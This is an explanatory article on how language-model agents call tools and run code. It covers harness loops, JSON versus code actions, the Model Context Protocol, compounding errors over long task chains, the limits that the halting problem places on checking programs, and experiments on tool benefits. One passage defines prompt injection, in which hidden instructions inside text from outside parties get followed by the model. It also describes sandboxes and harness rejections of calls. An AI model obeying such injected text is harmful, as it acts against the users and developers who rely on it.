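# Tool-using language model agents and the reliability of running model-written code

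## How a language model calls tools and runs code

A language model agent is a language model in a loop with software that executes its actions and returns the results. An action may be a single request, such as a database lookup, or a whole program. Agents search the web, update business records and repair software. Their reliability depends on both the text the model writes and the software that acts on it.

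A language model only takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces more tokens. The text it takes in is its prompt, and the context window is the largest amount of text it can handle at one time. Producing tokens does not open a file or send an email, so a model can write "I have deleted the file" while the file is still there. *How tool use works*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own".

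Engineers call the surrounding program the harness. It builds the model's prompt, parses the actions the model writes, executes them and enforces limits. A tool is a function that the model can call through the harness, such as a search, a database query or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Some tools only read information, while others have side effects, meaning lasting changes outside the conversation, such as a deleted file or a refund. Since a harness may execute programs that no person has read, developers often confine them to a sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files, networks, processes and credentials a program can reach.

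Researchers debate how much of an agent's performance comes from the harness. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of agent design, that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changes around the model rather than to the model itself. Their example is a software agent that has to add a feature to a large code base, run the tests and submit the change. The harness can supply stored notes on the project, enforce the correct form of each tool call, order the steps and handle failures, without any change to the model. This is their interpretation of the field, and they do not measure the harness's effect in that example, but it explains why a score for "a model" on an agent task always reflects both the model and the harness.

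### The loop, step by step

For each tool, the developer first writes a name, a description in plain English and a schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. Schemas are usually written in JSON, a text format for data with named fields. For example, a weather tool might require a `location` and allow an optional `unit` that must be either "celsius" or "fahrenheit". According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's API, the interface through which other programs send requests to the model, builds a system prompt from the tool definitions and the developer's own instructions. Anthropic's *Implement tool use* prints the template, which starts with an English sentence saying that tools are available, followed by formatting rules and the definitions. The prompt doesn't include the code that implements the tool, so the model must rely on the developer's description even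 when it is vague or outdated.

Next the model writes an action. Developers train models to write tool calls in a fixed text format, which differs between companies. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on a format called harmony and warns that they will not work correctly without it. The documentation of a parser for this format, vllm-mlx's *vllm_mlx.tool_parsers.harmony_tool_parser*, shows the raw text of a weather call. The text contains a marker for the channel that carries tool calls, the address `functions.get_weather`, a marker that announces JSON, the arguments `{"location": "San Francisco"}` and a closing marker. A final answer goes into a different channel. Most developers never see this text because the API converts it into a structured record first.

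Some models are also trained to use specific tools. Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for a few common tools, including a shell and a text editor, and has trained its models on thousands of successful runs with those exact schemas. The company says its models call these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, but gives no figures.

The harness then has to find the call in the model's output. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* documents an older format in which the mechanism is easy to see. The model wrote a block of text containing the call, and generation stopped at an agreed string of characters. The developer's program then ran the function and added the result to the conversation as text, with successful output in one kind of tag and error messages in another.

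Parsing can fail even when the model has chosen a sensible action. A developer described an example in *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a post on the forum of LangChain, a library for building agents. The agent handled questions that needed a couple of tool calls. On questions that needed about five or more, it at some point produced a raw tool call that the harness treated as the final answer, which ended the run early. The user would see a failed task whether the model or the parser caused the fault, and one post cannot establish which did or how common the fault is.

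The harness can reject a call even if it is valid. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the harness behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A developer can approve some tools in advance, block others and require a person's consent for the rest. If the harness rejects a call, the model gets a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. This harness can run several read-only tools at once, but it runs tools that change files one at a time to avoid conflicts.

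Most tools run in the developer's own application. For a few, including web search and code execution, Anthropic runs both the operation and the loop on its own servers, and a single request from the developer may set off several searches before a response comes back.

An observation is what the harness returns to the model after an action, such as output, an error message or the contents of a file. The harness appends it to the conversation and sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's call and the result. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so any information it needs about earlier steps must be in the conversation. A mistaken observation also stays there unless the harness removes it.

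The cycle normally repeats until the model writes a response without a tool call, which the harness takes as the answer. It can also end because the model refuses or uses up the tokens allowed for its response. Harnesses add other limits. In one experiment in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), each agent had at most ten turns, or passes through the loop. Anthropic's hosted version of Python limits each block of code that calls tools to 90 seconds. Claude Code's harness can cap both turns and spending, but by default it caps neither. An agent that stops at a limit may leave a task half done, with some side effects already in place.

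### One task in two formats

Suppose a user asks for the total of unpaid invoices across 40 customers, numbered C01 to C40. The harness gives the model one tool, `get_invoices`, which takes a customer number and returns that customer's invoices. The customers and amounts are fictional, but the formats follow Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, with some bookkeeping fields left out.

In the first version the agent works through JSON calls. A JSON call is an action written as a structured record that names one tool and its arguments. For the first customer the model emits this:

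```json
{"name": "get_invoices", "input": {"customer_id": "C01"}}
```

The harness runs the lookup and returns the observation:

```json
[{"invoice": "1001", "amount": 250, "status": "unpaid"},
 {"invoice": "1002", "amount": 400, "status": "paid"}]
```

The model then emits the same record with `C02`, and so on up to `C40`. It may write several calls in one turn, so the job could take 40 turns or far fewer. In every case the context ends up holding 40 calls and 40 results, including all the paid invoices that have no bearing on the question. The model still has to pick out the unpaid amounts and add them. It can write out the sum as text or, if the harness offers a calculator, copy the amounts into one more JSON call. The loop ends when it writes an answer:

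```text
The 40 customers owe $18,460 in unpaid invoices.
```

In the second version the model writes a code action, which is an action in the form of a program that the harness executes. Companies also call this programmatic tool calling or code mode. The harness presents the same tool as a Python function, and the model emits:

```python
import json

total = 0
for n in range(1, 41):
    reply = await get_invoices({"customer_id": f"C{n:02d}"})
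    for invoice in json.loads(reply):
        if invoice["status"] == "unpaid":
            total += invoice["amount"]

print(f"Unpaid total: {total}")
```

The program goes through the customer numbers in turn, fetches each customer's invoices, adds the amount of every unpaid one to a running total and prints the total at the end. The observation is short:

```json
{"stdout": "Unpaid total: 18460\n", "stderr": "", "return_code": 0}
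```

The first field holds whatever the program printed and the second holds any error messages. A return code of 0 conventionally means that the program finished without an error. The model then writes the same one-line answer as before.

The program still makes 40 lookups. In Anthropic's implementation, the program runs in a sandbox on the company's servers and pauses each time it calls `get_invoices`. The API passes the request to the developer's application, with a label identifying the program that made it. The application returns the invoices, and the program resumes. Only the program's final output enters the model's context.

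The two versions can therefore fail in different ways. With JSON calls, the model handles every record itself and may miscopy an amount. But if customer C17 has an invoice marked "overdue" instead of "unpaid", the record is in the model's context and the model can take account of it. With a code action, the model writes the rule for selecting invoices before it has seen any. Python will add the amounts correctly but skip the overdue invoice without raising an error. To catch the problem, the model would have had to foresee it or print some of the data for inspection. Experiments are needed to measure how often either fault occurs in practice.

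The formats overlap more than the example suggests. In Anthropic's API, the program above is sent in a JSON record as the argument of a tool named `code_execution`. Similarly, a call to a shell tool is a record that names the shell and has a command or script as its argument. OpenAI's *Function calling* covers both tools defined by a JSON schema and custom tools that accept free-form text. If the model writes a program and the harness runs it, the agent has taken a code action and the harness needs the same precautions, whether or not the program is wrapped in JSON.

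### A common way of offering tools

The `get_invoices` tool above works only in the harness it was written for. If every agent needs its own connection to every service, the connections multiply quickly, and each has its own quirks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard meant to solve this problem. A service provider writes one MCP server, and any application that supports the protocol can use its tools. Anthropic launched MCP in November 2024, according to the company's *Code execution with MCP*. According to the news site Forkast, the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, took over stewardship of the protocol in December 2025.

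Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes three pieces of software. The host is the AI application, for example a code editor with an agent inside it. The host creates one client for each connection, and each client talks to one server, which is the program that offers the tools. A server may run on the same machine as the host or somewhere else on the internet. The client can ask for a list of tools, and the server replies with the name, description and input schema of each. To use one, the client sends a message like this, shown without its metadata:

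```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_invoices",
            "arguments": {"customer_id": "C01"}}}
```

The model does not write this message. In the 2025 version of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the model selects a tool, the client sends the request to the server, the server returns a result, and the client passes the result to the model. MCP standardises the connection between harness and tool but does not change the loop. Servers can also offer reusable prompt templates and data for the model to read. The application decides how to manage the context, and the protocol cannot guarantee that a tool's description is accurate or that its results are right.

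In the current version of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, client and server no longer open a session with each other. Every request carries all the information the server needs to process it, which makes it easier to spread requests over many machines (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When a tool has to keep track of something between calls, such as a half-finished order, the release post recommends that the tool return an explicit handle, which the model must then copy into the next call. The maintainers found that this works better than state hidden in the connection. A server can also respond to a call by requesting more input, for example to get a user's confirmation before running a query that deletes data.

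MCP is widely used. The release post reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the main development kits, though that count probably includes many automated rebuilds of the same programs. In *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026), the Agentic AI Foundation calls MCP the standard method for connecting agents to outside tools. The foundation has an obvious interest in MCP's success, but competing suppliers, including Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, also endorsed the July release.

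A harness can offer MCP tools in either format. Most MCP clients load every tool definition into the context at the start and let the model call the tools directly. Anthropic has described an alternative that turns each tool into a small code file. The agent looks through the files, reads the definitions it needs and writes a program that uses them. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, calls its version "Code Mode". Anthropic acknowledges that this approach requires a secure environment for running the programs, with resource limits and monitoring. Both formats bring in text from outside parties, which can carry hidden instructions that the model then follows, an attack called prompt injection.

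### Code as an action and code as a product

The invoice program exists to produce one number. The harness runs it moments after the model writes it, probably without anyone reading it first, and it has no use afterwards. Models also write code as a product, which people are supposed to review, test and ship, and which may then run for years on other people's data. The two uses call for different evidence of reliability. If an error in a code action shows up at all, it appears during the task as a wrong answer or an unwanted side effect. An error in delivered code can pass every check before the code ships and cause damage months later, and whether anyone catches it depends on the reviewers as well as the model.

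A single session often contains both. Anthropic's documentation describes one that starts with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" (`auth.ts` is a code file). In the first turn, the model calls the shell to run the project's tests, and the observation shows three failures. In the second, it reads the code file and the test file. In the third, it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all of them pass. The model then writes a short closing message, and the loop ends because that message contains no tool call. The test commands were actions, needed only until they returned their output. The edited file is a product, and although it has passed three tests, no person has looked at it yet. If the developer had set a limit of two turns, the agent would have stopped before making the edit.

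Code written as a disposable action can also become part of the agent's own software. Anthropic suggests that an agent save programs that have worked and reuse them as functions in later tasks. This saved code may never have gone through the review that a delivered product would normally get.

### How the methods developed

The main ideas appeared within about two years. In 2022, researchers at AI21 Labs published MRKL, a design in which a router sends each query either to a language model or to a specialised module such as a calculator. Later that year, ReAct, by Yao and colleagues, had a model alternate between written reasoning and short text commands, such as a Wikipedia search, and continue from each result. Current agents use the same loop. PAL, by Gao and colleagues, also from 2022, had the model write a Python program for a word problem and left the calculation to the Python interpreter.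 In 2023, Schick and colleagues at Meta trained Toolformer to insert tool calls into its own text, keeping the calls that helped it predict the words that followed. OpenAI added function calling to its API in June 2023, so developers no longer had to invent their own text format and parser. In 2024, CodeAct, by Wang and colleagues, combined PAL's program-writing with ReAct's loop. The model wrote every action as Python code and could revise its next program based on the last result or error message.

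Companies then built the same pieces into commercial products. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* documents a 2025 beta that let Claude models run Python in a sandbox during a conversation. Anthropic's *Advanced tool use* later introduced programmatic tool calling, in which such code can call the developer's own tools. Coding agents of 2025 and 2026, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, let a model use a shell and edit files, and the loop can run for dozens of tool calls on one request. According to Zhou and colleagues, developers between 2022 and 2026 looked for capability first in the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), then in the prompt and finally in the harness.

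## What theory says about tools, long task chains and checking programs

Developers adopted tools because agents did better with them. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) tried to prove why, mainly for models that can run Python. Their theorems cover what a model could produce, not how often an agent finishes a long task. Researchers study that with simple probability. Older results from computer science also show limits on how far anyone can check a model's program before running it.

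### What a tool makes possible

Lin and Xu start from the trajectory, which is the full text of a run, including whatever the tools return. For a given prompt, a model's support is the set of trajectories to which it assigns a probability above zero. Because a language model typically assigns almost any string of tokens some tiny probability, this set is too large to be much use. Lin and Xu also use the empirical support, which contains only the trajectories whose probability is at least a threshold, ε. With ε = 0.001, these are the trajectories that would occur at least once in a thousand runs on average.

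Their first theorem states that, for some threshold and some family of problems, a tool strictly enlarges the empirical support. In other words, the model keeps every trajectory it had and gains at least one. The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that answers each new input with a random string of m bits (zeros and ones) and always gives the same answer to the same input. The task is to report the box's answer to a particular input. A model that can call the box simply copies the answer. The same model without the box has to guess, and is right with probability 2^-m. If y is a correct trajectory, the two probabilities are related like this:

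```text
probability of y without the tool = probability of y with the tool × 2^-m
```

For example, m = 20 allows 1,048,576 different strings. If the model with the tool produces y in half its runs, the model without it produces y about once in two million runs. At a threshold of 0.001, y is in the first model's empirical support but not in the second's.

The black box is an idealisation. Real hash functions, which scramble data in a similar way, use published algorithms that a model could in principle work through in text. The argument fits better where the model lacks the information altogether, as with a customer's balance in a private database. Lin and Xu extend the argument informally to search engines and databases, reasoning that the less predictable the returned text is, the less likely a model is to guess it.

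The second theorem is about length. A model might imitate a program by narrating every step in words, but it has a limited number of tokens. Lin and Xu group trajectories that solve the problem with the same core algorithm into a strategy. A strategy is in the model's feasible support under a budget of B tokens if at least one of its trajectories has a nonzero probability and uses at most B tokens, counting the prompt, the model's own text and all tool inputs and outputs.

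Suppose the task is to test every whole number up to ten million. A Python loop for this takes a few dozen tokens, and raising the upper bound adds at most a few digits. A model that works through the task in text has to mention each number. At ten tokens per number, it would reach a 16,000-token limit after 1,600 numbers.

### Gaps in the two proofs

The first theorem requires every trajectory above the threshold without the tool to stay above it with the tool. Lin and Xu show only that a model with a tool can, by never calling it, give each of these trajectories some nonzero probability. But a model that calls its tool has less probability left for plain text. Suppose a text-only solution has a probability of 0.0015 without the tool, and the model uses the tool in half its runs when it has one. The solution's probability could fall to 0.00075, below a threshold of 0.001, and the solution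 would drop out of the empirical support.

The theorem can probably be repaired, because it needs only one threshold and one family of problems. If a model without the tool spreads its guesses evenly over a million strings, none of its trajectories reaches a probability of 0.001. Its empirical support is then empty, so adding the tool cannot remove anything from it. The August 2025 version of the proof does not include this step.

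The second theorem states its conditions in the wrong order. It claims that there is a single problem size at which the tool gives an advantage under any token budget. This is false, because if the task is to test 10,000 numbers, a budget of a million tokens leaves plenty of room to narrate them all. The proof fixes the budget first and then chooses a problem too large for it, so it supports the weaker claim that for every budget there is some problem size beyond which the narration no longer fits but the loop still does. This is enough in practice, since a real model has a fixed budget and users bring it problems of all sizes.

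Even the corrected theorem is about strategies, not the answers they produce. Adding the numbers from 1 to n one at a time takes n steps, but the formula n(n+1)/2 gives the same total in one line. The token budget also excludes running time, so a loop with 10^30 passes fits within it because the loop takes very few tokens to write, even though it would not finish in anyone's lifetime.

Neither theorem shows that the model will make the right tool call. A strategy that the model would try once in a trillion runs still counts as feasible, and so does the earlier invoice program that silently skips overdue invoices. Lin and Xu also ran experiments, which provide more evidence of how often a tool helps in practice.

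### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose a task takes n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the result. If errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another, the agent completes the task with probability p^n. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

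In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to calculate how long a task can be before success drops below a chosen rate s. The limit is roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where ln is the natural logarithm and p is the accuracy per step. For a success rate of 50%, an agent can manage about 69 steps with 99% accuracy per step and about 693 with 99.9%, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

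The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If the agent catches and repairs a share r of its errors, the chance that a step leaves a lasting error is (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.99 and r = 0.8, that is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The probability of completing 100 steps becomes 0.998^100, or about 0.82.

| Accuracy per step | Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success drops below 50% |
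|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | none | 0.6% | 14 |
| 95% | 80% | 37% | 69 |
| 99% | none | 37% | 69 |
| 99% | 80% | 82% | 347 |
| 99.9% | none | 90% | 693 |
| 99.9% | 80% | 98% | 3,466 |

Repairing 80% of errors has the same effect as making 80% fewer. But this assumes that each repair is immediate and complete, and that the agent never "repairs" a correct step. An agent can't fully undo some side effects, such as an email sent to the wrong customer.

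The figure of 80% is only an illustration, and one study of failed runs suggests that agents can be much worse at recovery. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failures of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. A language model labelled the failures, so individual labels may be wrong. The sample also excludes every run that an agent rescued, so it cannot be used to estimate r.

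### Whether the error rate stays the same

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption that error rates stay constant, using a task that needs no planning. They gave the model a dictionary pairing five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. They tested two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without written reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best performer, the largest Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

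To separate new mistakes from inherited ones, the researchers scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure also fell as the run went on, so the error rate was not constant.

The researchers then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, which suggests that the length of the context reduces it. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Earlier mistakes in the context make a model more likely to make another, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they still got worse after a faulty one. Self-conditioning also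 violates the independence assumption, because one error raises the chance of the next.

Qwen3 models trained to reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because of their training, or because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. Telling models to recheck their totals worked less well. It helped the Gemma3 models in early turns, but the extra text then filled their context. It made almost no difference to the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

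In a separate test with many words in a single turn, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. Newer models have replaced both. The task is artificial, and an agent with Python could do it in a short loop. Sinha and colleagues present their results as observations about the models of the time, not permanent limits. They also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct in those benchmarks is subjective.

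A later experiment suggests that an agent has several error rates, which can change differently over a run. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records without written reasoning. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and recognise whether it had seen the record before. The error rate for recognising duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second, but the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Part of the rise came from later steps being harder, because a record last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier can only appear late in the run.

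The counter was fragile in other conditions. When Serval put irrelevant text before each message, it failed in all 20 runs. In another test, he added 10 to the counter in one of the model's own answers. The model carried the wrong value forward in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When he placed the true count before every later message, the model returned to the right value in all 20 runs, usually after one step. These results come from one small model on an artificial task, but they suggest that a harness should store such values itself rather than rely on the model to carry them.

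Errors can also cluster in particular tasks, which makes long chains more successful than p^n predicts. Suppose an agent is perfect on nine tasks in ten and has 90% accuracy per step on the tenth. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, but it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks instead of the 37% given by 0.99^100.

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind in a benchmark of business software tasks. They tested 19 models on single subtasks and on chains of up to 20. If subtasks failed independently, the single-subtask results would predict 41% success on the longest chains, but the models achieved 74%. Both figures exclude two groups of chains in which no model had passed the 20-subtask version. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final result and the earlier steps it depends on. Multiplying single-subtask scores is therefore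 a poor way to forecast success on this benchmark's chains, but the results don't show how much of the gap is due to clustered errors.

The same clustering makes a popular measure of progress harder to interpret. METR, which evaluates AI models, plots agents' success rate against how long each task takes people. Success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant error rate would predict. In 2026 Toby Ord, a philosopher who had earlier favoured a constant rate, concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curve cannot support this conclusion. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve, because most successes on long tasks come from the easy ones.

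Running each task several times helps to separate the two explanations because it shows how much tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs found no evidence that the failure rate falls within tasks. For five leading models in the earlier of two data releases, it suggested that the rate rises. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. These results rest on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, including that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer.

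### Why no program can check every program

If agents make mistakes, it would be useful to have a checker that reads each program before the harness runs it and decides whether it is harmless. But even if "harmless" has a precise meaning, such as "never deletes a customer record", no checker can finish and give the right answer for every program.

The reason goes back to the halting problem, which grew out of Alan Turing's work in 1936. The problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Imagine that someone has written a function called `halts` that always answers correctly. A program's code is itself text, so one program can take another as its input. It is then possible to write this:

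```python
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:
            pass
    else:
        return
```

Suppose a function `halts` could always predict correctly whether a program stops on a given input. Another function, `contrary`, could then use `halts` to check whether a program stops when its input is its own code. If the answer is yes, `contrary` loops forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When `contrary` runs on its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what `halts` predicts, so a `halts` function that is always right cannot exist.

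The same difficulty applies to deleting records. Take any calculation that touches no files and put it in front of a deletion:

```python
def job():
    calculate()
    delete_all_records()
```

Suppose a program runs a calculation and then deletes some records, so that it deletes them if and only if the calculation finishes. A checker that could always predict the deletion could tell whether any calculation finishes. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve. Henry Gordon Rice proved a general version in 1953. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. A language model used as the checker has the same limit, because it also runs as a program.

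Rice's theorem concerns what a program does, not how its text looks. A checker can easily tell whether the code contains the word `delete`, but the word may be in a line that never runs, and a harmful program may not contain it. The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of possible states, so a checker could in principle examine them all, but one gigabyte of memory alone has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states.

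Some programs can still be checked. The invoice program goes through 40 customer numbers and calls one tool that only reads data, so it is easy to see that it will stop if each lookup returns. The theorems rule out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs. A practical checker can avoid this problem by also answering "don't know", in which case the harness can refuse to run the program, although this means rejecting some harmless programs.

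### What checks can still guarantee

Leaving features out of a language makes more of its programs checkable. If its only loops go through a list of fixed length, and functions cannot call themselves, every program will stop, provided that the tools it calls also return. If the language has no file commands, its programs cannot delete a file directly. JSON calls are an extreme case, because the harness can compare the tool's name and arguments with a list of what it permits. But a permitted refund tool can still pay the wrong customer, and a program that is certain to stop may take too long to be useful.

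A type checker reads a program before it runs and looks for operations on the wrong kind of data, such as adding a customer's name to an amount. In a language with a strict enough type system, a program that passes cannot contain certain kinds of error. An ordinary type check would not catch the fault in the invoice program, because "unpaid" and "overdue" are both text. If the developer instead defined a type listing every possible status, type checkers in some languages would reject a program that did not handle "overdue".

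A timeout ends a program after a set time, such as the 90 seconds in Anthropic's hosted Python, so the harness doesn't have to predict whether the program would ever stop. A sandbox similarly enforces its limits while the program runs. But a timeout may cut off a correct program that needed two more seconds. It might stop a program after 23 of 40 refunds, leaving the agent to find out which customers have been paid.

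The strongest guarantee is a mathematical proof about one particular program. A person or a language model specifies exactly what the program should do, then writes a proof that it does so for every permitted input. Finding such a proof may be hard, and no method finds one in every case, but software called a proof assistant can check a finished proof mechanically, step by step. The guarantee holds only if the assumptions about tools and data are true.

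The value of a proof also depends on the specification. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025), a paper on translating mathematics into the language of a proof assistant, points out that the software can verify a proof but cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. For example, a specification for the invoice program might require the sum of all invoices marked "unpaid". A valid proof could show that the program meets this specification, but the total would still omit customer C17's overdue invoice because it isn't marked "unpaid".

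## Experiments with and without tools, and with code instead of JSON calls

The theorems of Lin and Xu concern what a model could produce with a tool. To measure how much tools help in practice, researchers run a model on the same tasks with and without them, and compare code actions with JSON calls in the same way. The prompt and the harness also always change a little between runs, and sometimes the model has had different training, so a difference in scores may have several causes.

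### Mathematics with a Python interpreter

Gao and colleagues ran an early test of PAL, the program-writing method of 2022, using OpenAI's Codex model on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Codex solved 65.6% of them when it reasoned in words and 72.0% when it wrote programs. When the researchers replaced numbers in the problems with much larger ones, accuracy fell to 23.1% with reasoning in words, but only to 61.2% with programs. The problems needed the same reasoning as before, so much of the benefit probably came from leaving the arithmetic to Python.

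Lin and Xu tested Qwen3-8B on harder mathematics. They used problems from the AIME, an American school competition, and 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad questions. They trained one version of the model to use Python and compared it with a version that reasoned only in text. They trained the Python version with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training favours successful attempts. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds.

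| Problems | Attempts (k) | Text only | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 51.8% | 68.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 1 | 35.9% | 51.3% |
| Omni-MATH | 256 | 68.4% | 82.0% |

Allowing many attempts per problem (a high k) shows whether the model can solve it at all. The AIME gap at 256 attempts is only three problems, 29 out of 30 against 26. The Omni-MATH result is more informative. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 15.4% of the problems only with Python and 1.8% only without it.

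To test whether Python helps only with heavy calculation, Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1 (abstract) to 5 (solvable with a standard algorithm). The version with Python had its largest lead on the problems best suited to algorithms, but it was still about 9 points ahead on the least suited ones at 256 attempts. One of the least suited problems asked for the largest number with a certain property involving the roots of cubic equations. The model guessed √3 from a symmetrical case, used Python to compute the roots in other cases that might have disproved the guess, and then derived the answer with algebra.

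Training may account for part of these gains. The Python version had gone through reinforcement learning, but the pass@k results label the text version simply as Qwen3-8B, which suggests it had not. Practice on competition problems could have raised the score at k = 1. Training is a weaker explanation for the gain at k = 256, because earlier research cited by Lin and Xu found that reinforcement learning on text alone often improves a model's first attempt without helping it solve a wider range of problems.

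### A whole computer as the tool

In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on tasks other than programming, with and without a sandbox that provided a shell, a file editor, Python, a few scientific libraries and internet access. Because a model with internet access might look up the answers, they reworded the questions and checked a sample of the runs by hand. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost with the sandbox.

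| Model | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
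| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

Scores rose in 34 of the 42 cases. Some of the gains are easy to explain. One task was to write three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common. The model wrote a program to count the characters and look for shared words, then searched combinations of phrases until it found 363 that met both conditions. In a chemistry task that gave only the names of compounds, a model installed software that converts names into molecular structures.

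Only Claude and DeepSeek scored higher with the sandbox in all six areas. GPT-5 fell from 55.8% to 49.0% in biomedicine, where runs were shortest, and the researchers suggest that models did not make full use of the computer there. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, did worse in four areas. It averaged 23.7 turns per task, against 12.6 for the other models, but fewer than 3% of its turns involved calculation. After Cheng and colleagues trained it inside the sandbox, its maths score rose from 32.5% to 53.3% with the sandbox and from 46.0% to 51.0% without it, so the sandbox added only about two points after training.

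The sandbox produced small gains on long documents when the harness stored them as files, but some models scored far lower when it left them in the prompt. Claude scored 60.5% without the sandbox, with the documents in the prompt, and 61.8% with the sandbox and the documents stored as files. With the sandbox and the documents still in the prompt, it scored 11.9%. DeepSeek's score fell from 60.8% to 16.8% in the same condition, while GPT-5's did not change.

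Storing the documents as files also saved money, cutting token use on these tasks by 72% to 87% in the four models for which the researchers measured costs. On the other five kinds of task combined, the same models used 1.2 to 5.9 times as many tokens with the sandbox as without it. The effect on speed varied, with one model answering questions at 0.6 times its former rate and another at 2.2 times. Running the programs took less than 4% of the total time, so most of the delay came from the model generating text.

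### Worse scores from a tool the model hardly uses

A model can do worse with a tool even if it almost never calls it. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models a Python tool for BeyondAIME, a set of difficult competition problems. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 66.0% without the tool and 58.0% with it, and its pass@4 fell from 79% to 68%. Its average number of calls rounded to 0.00. The drop was probably caused by the change in the prompt, which now offered a tool, since the model made too few calls for Python's output to explain it. The researchers conclude that such a prompt easily disrupts the model's reasoning.

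Using the tool more did not prevent a drop in score. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, which isn't trained to reason at length, called Python an average of 1.38 times per problem, and its score fell from 51.3% to 39.5%.

A tool call can also make a wrong answer look right. In one run, a model worked through a counting problem in text and got 75.625, which can't be a number of objects. It then called Python once, with a program that used the same faulty assumptions and rounded the result down. The model answered 75, but the correct answer was 88. A program that computed the count independently could have exposed the mistake.

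### Early evidence for code over JSON

In the 2024 CodeAct study, Wang and colleagues wrote 82 tasks that typically needed several calls to several tools, such as planning a trip or processing financial data. They tested 17 models with three action formats: Python code, JSON and short text commands. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 61 tasks (74.4%) with code, 43 (52.4%) with JSON and 44 (53.7%) with text. It averaged 5.5 turns with code and 7.6 with JSON.

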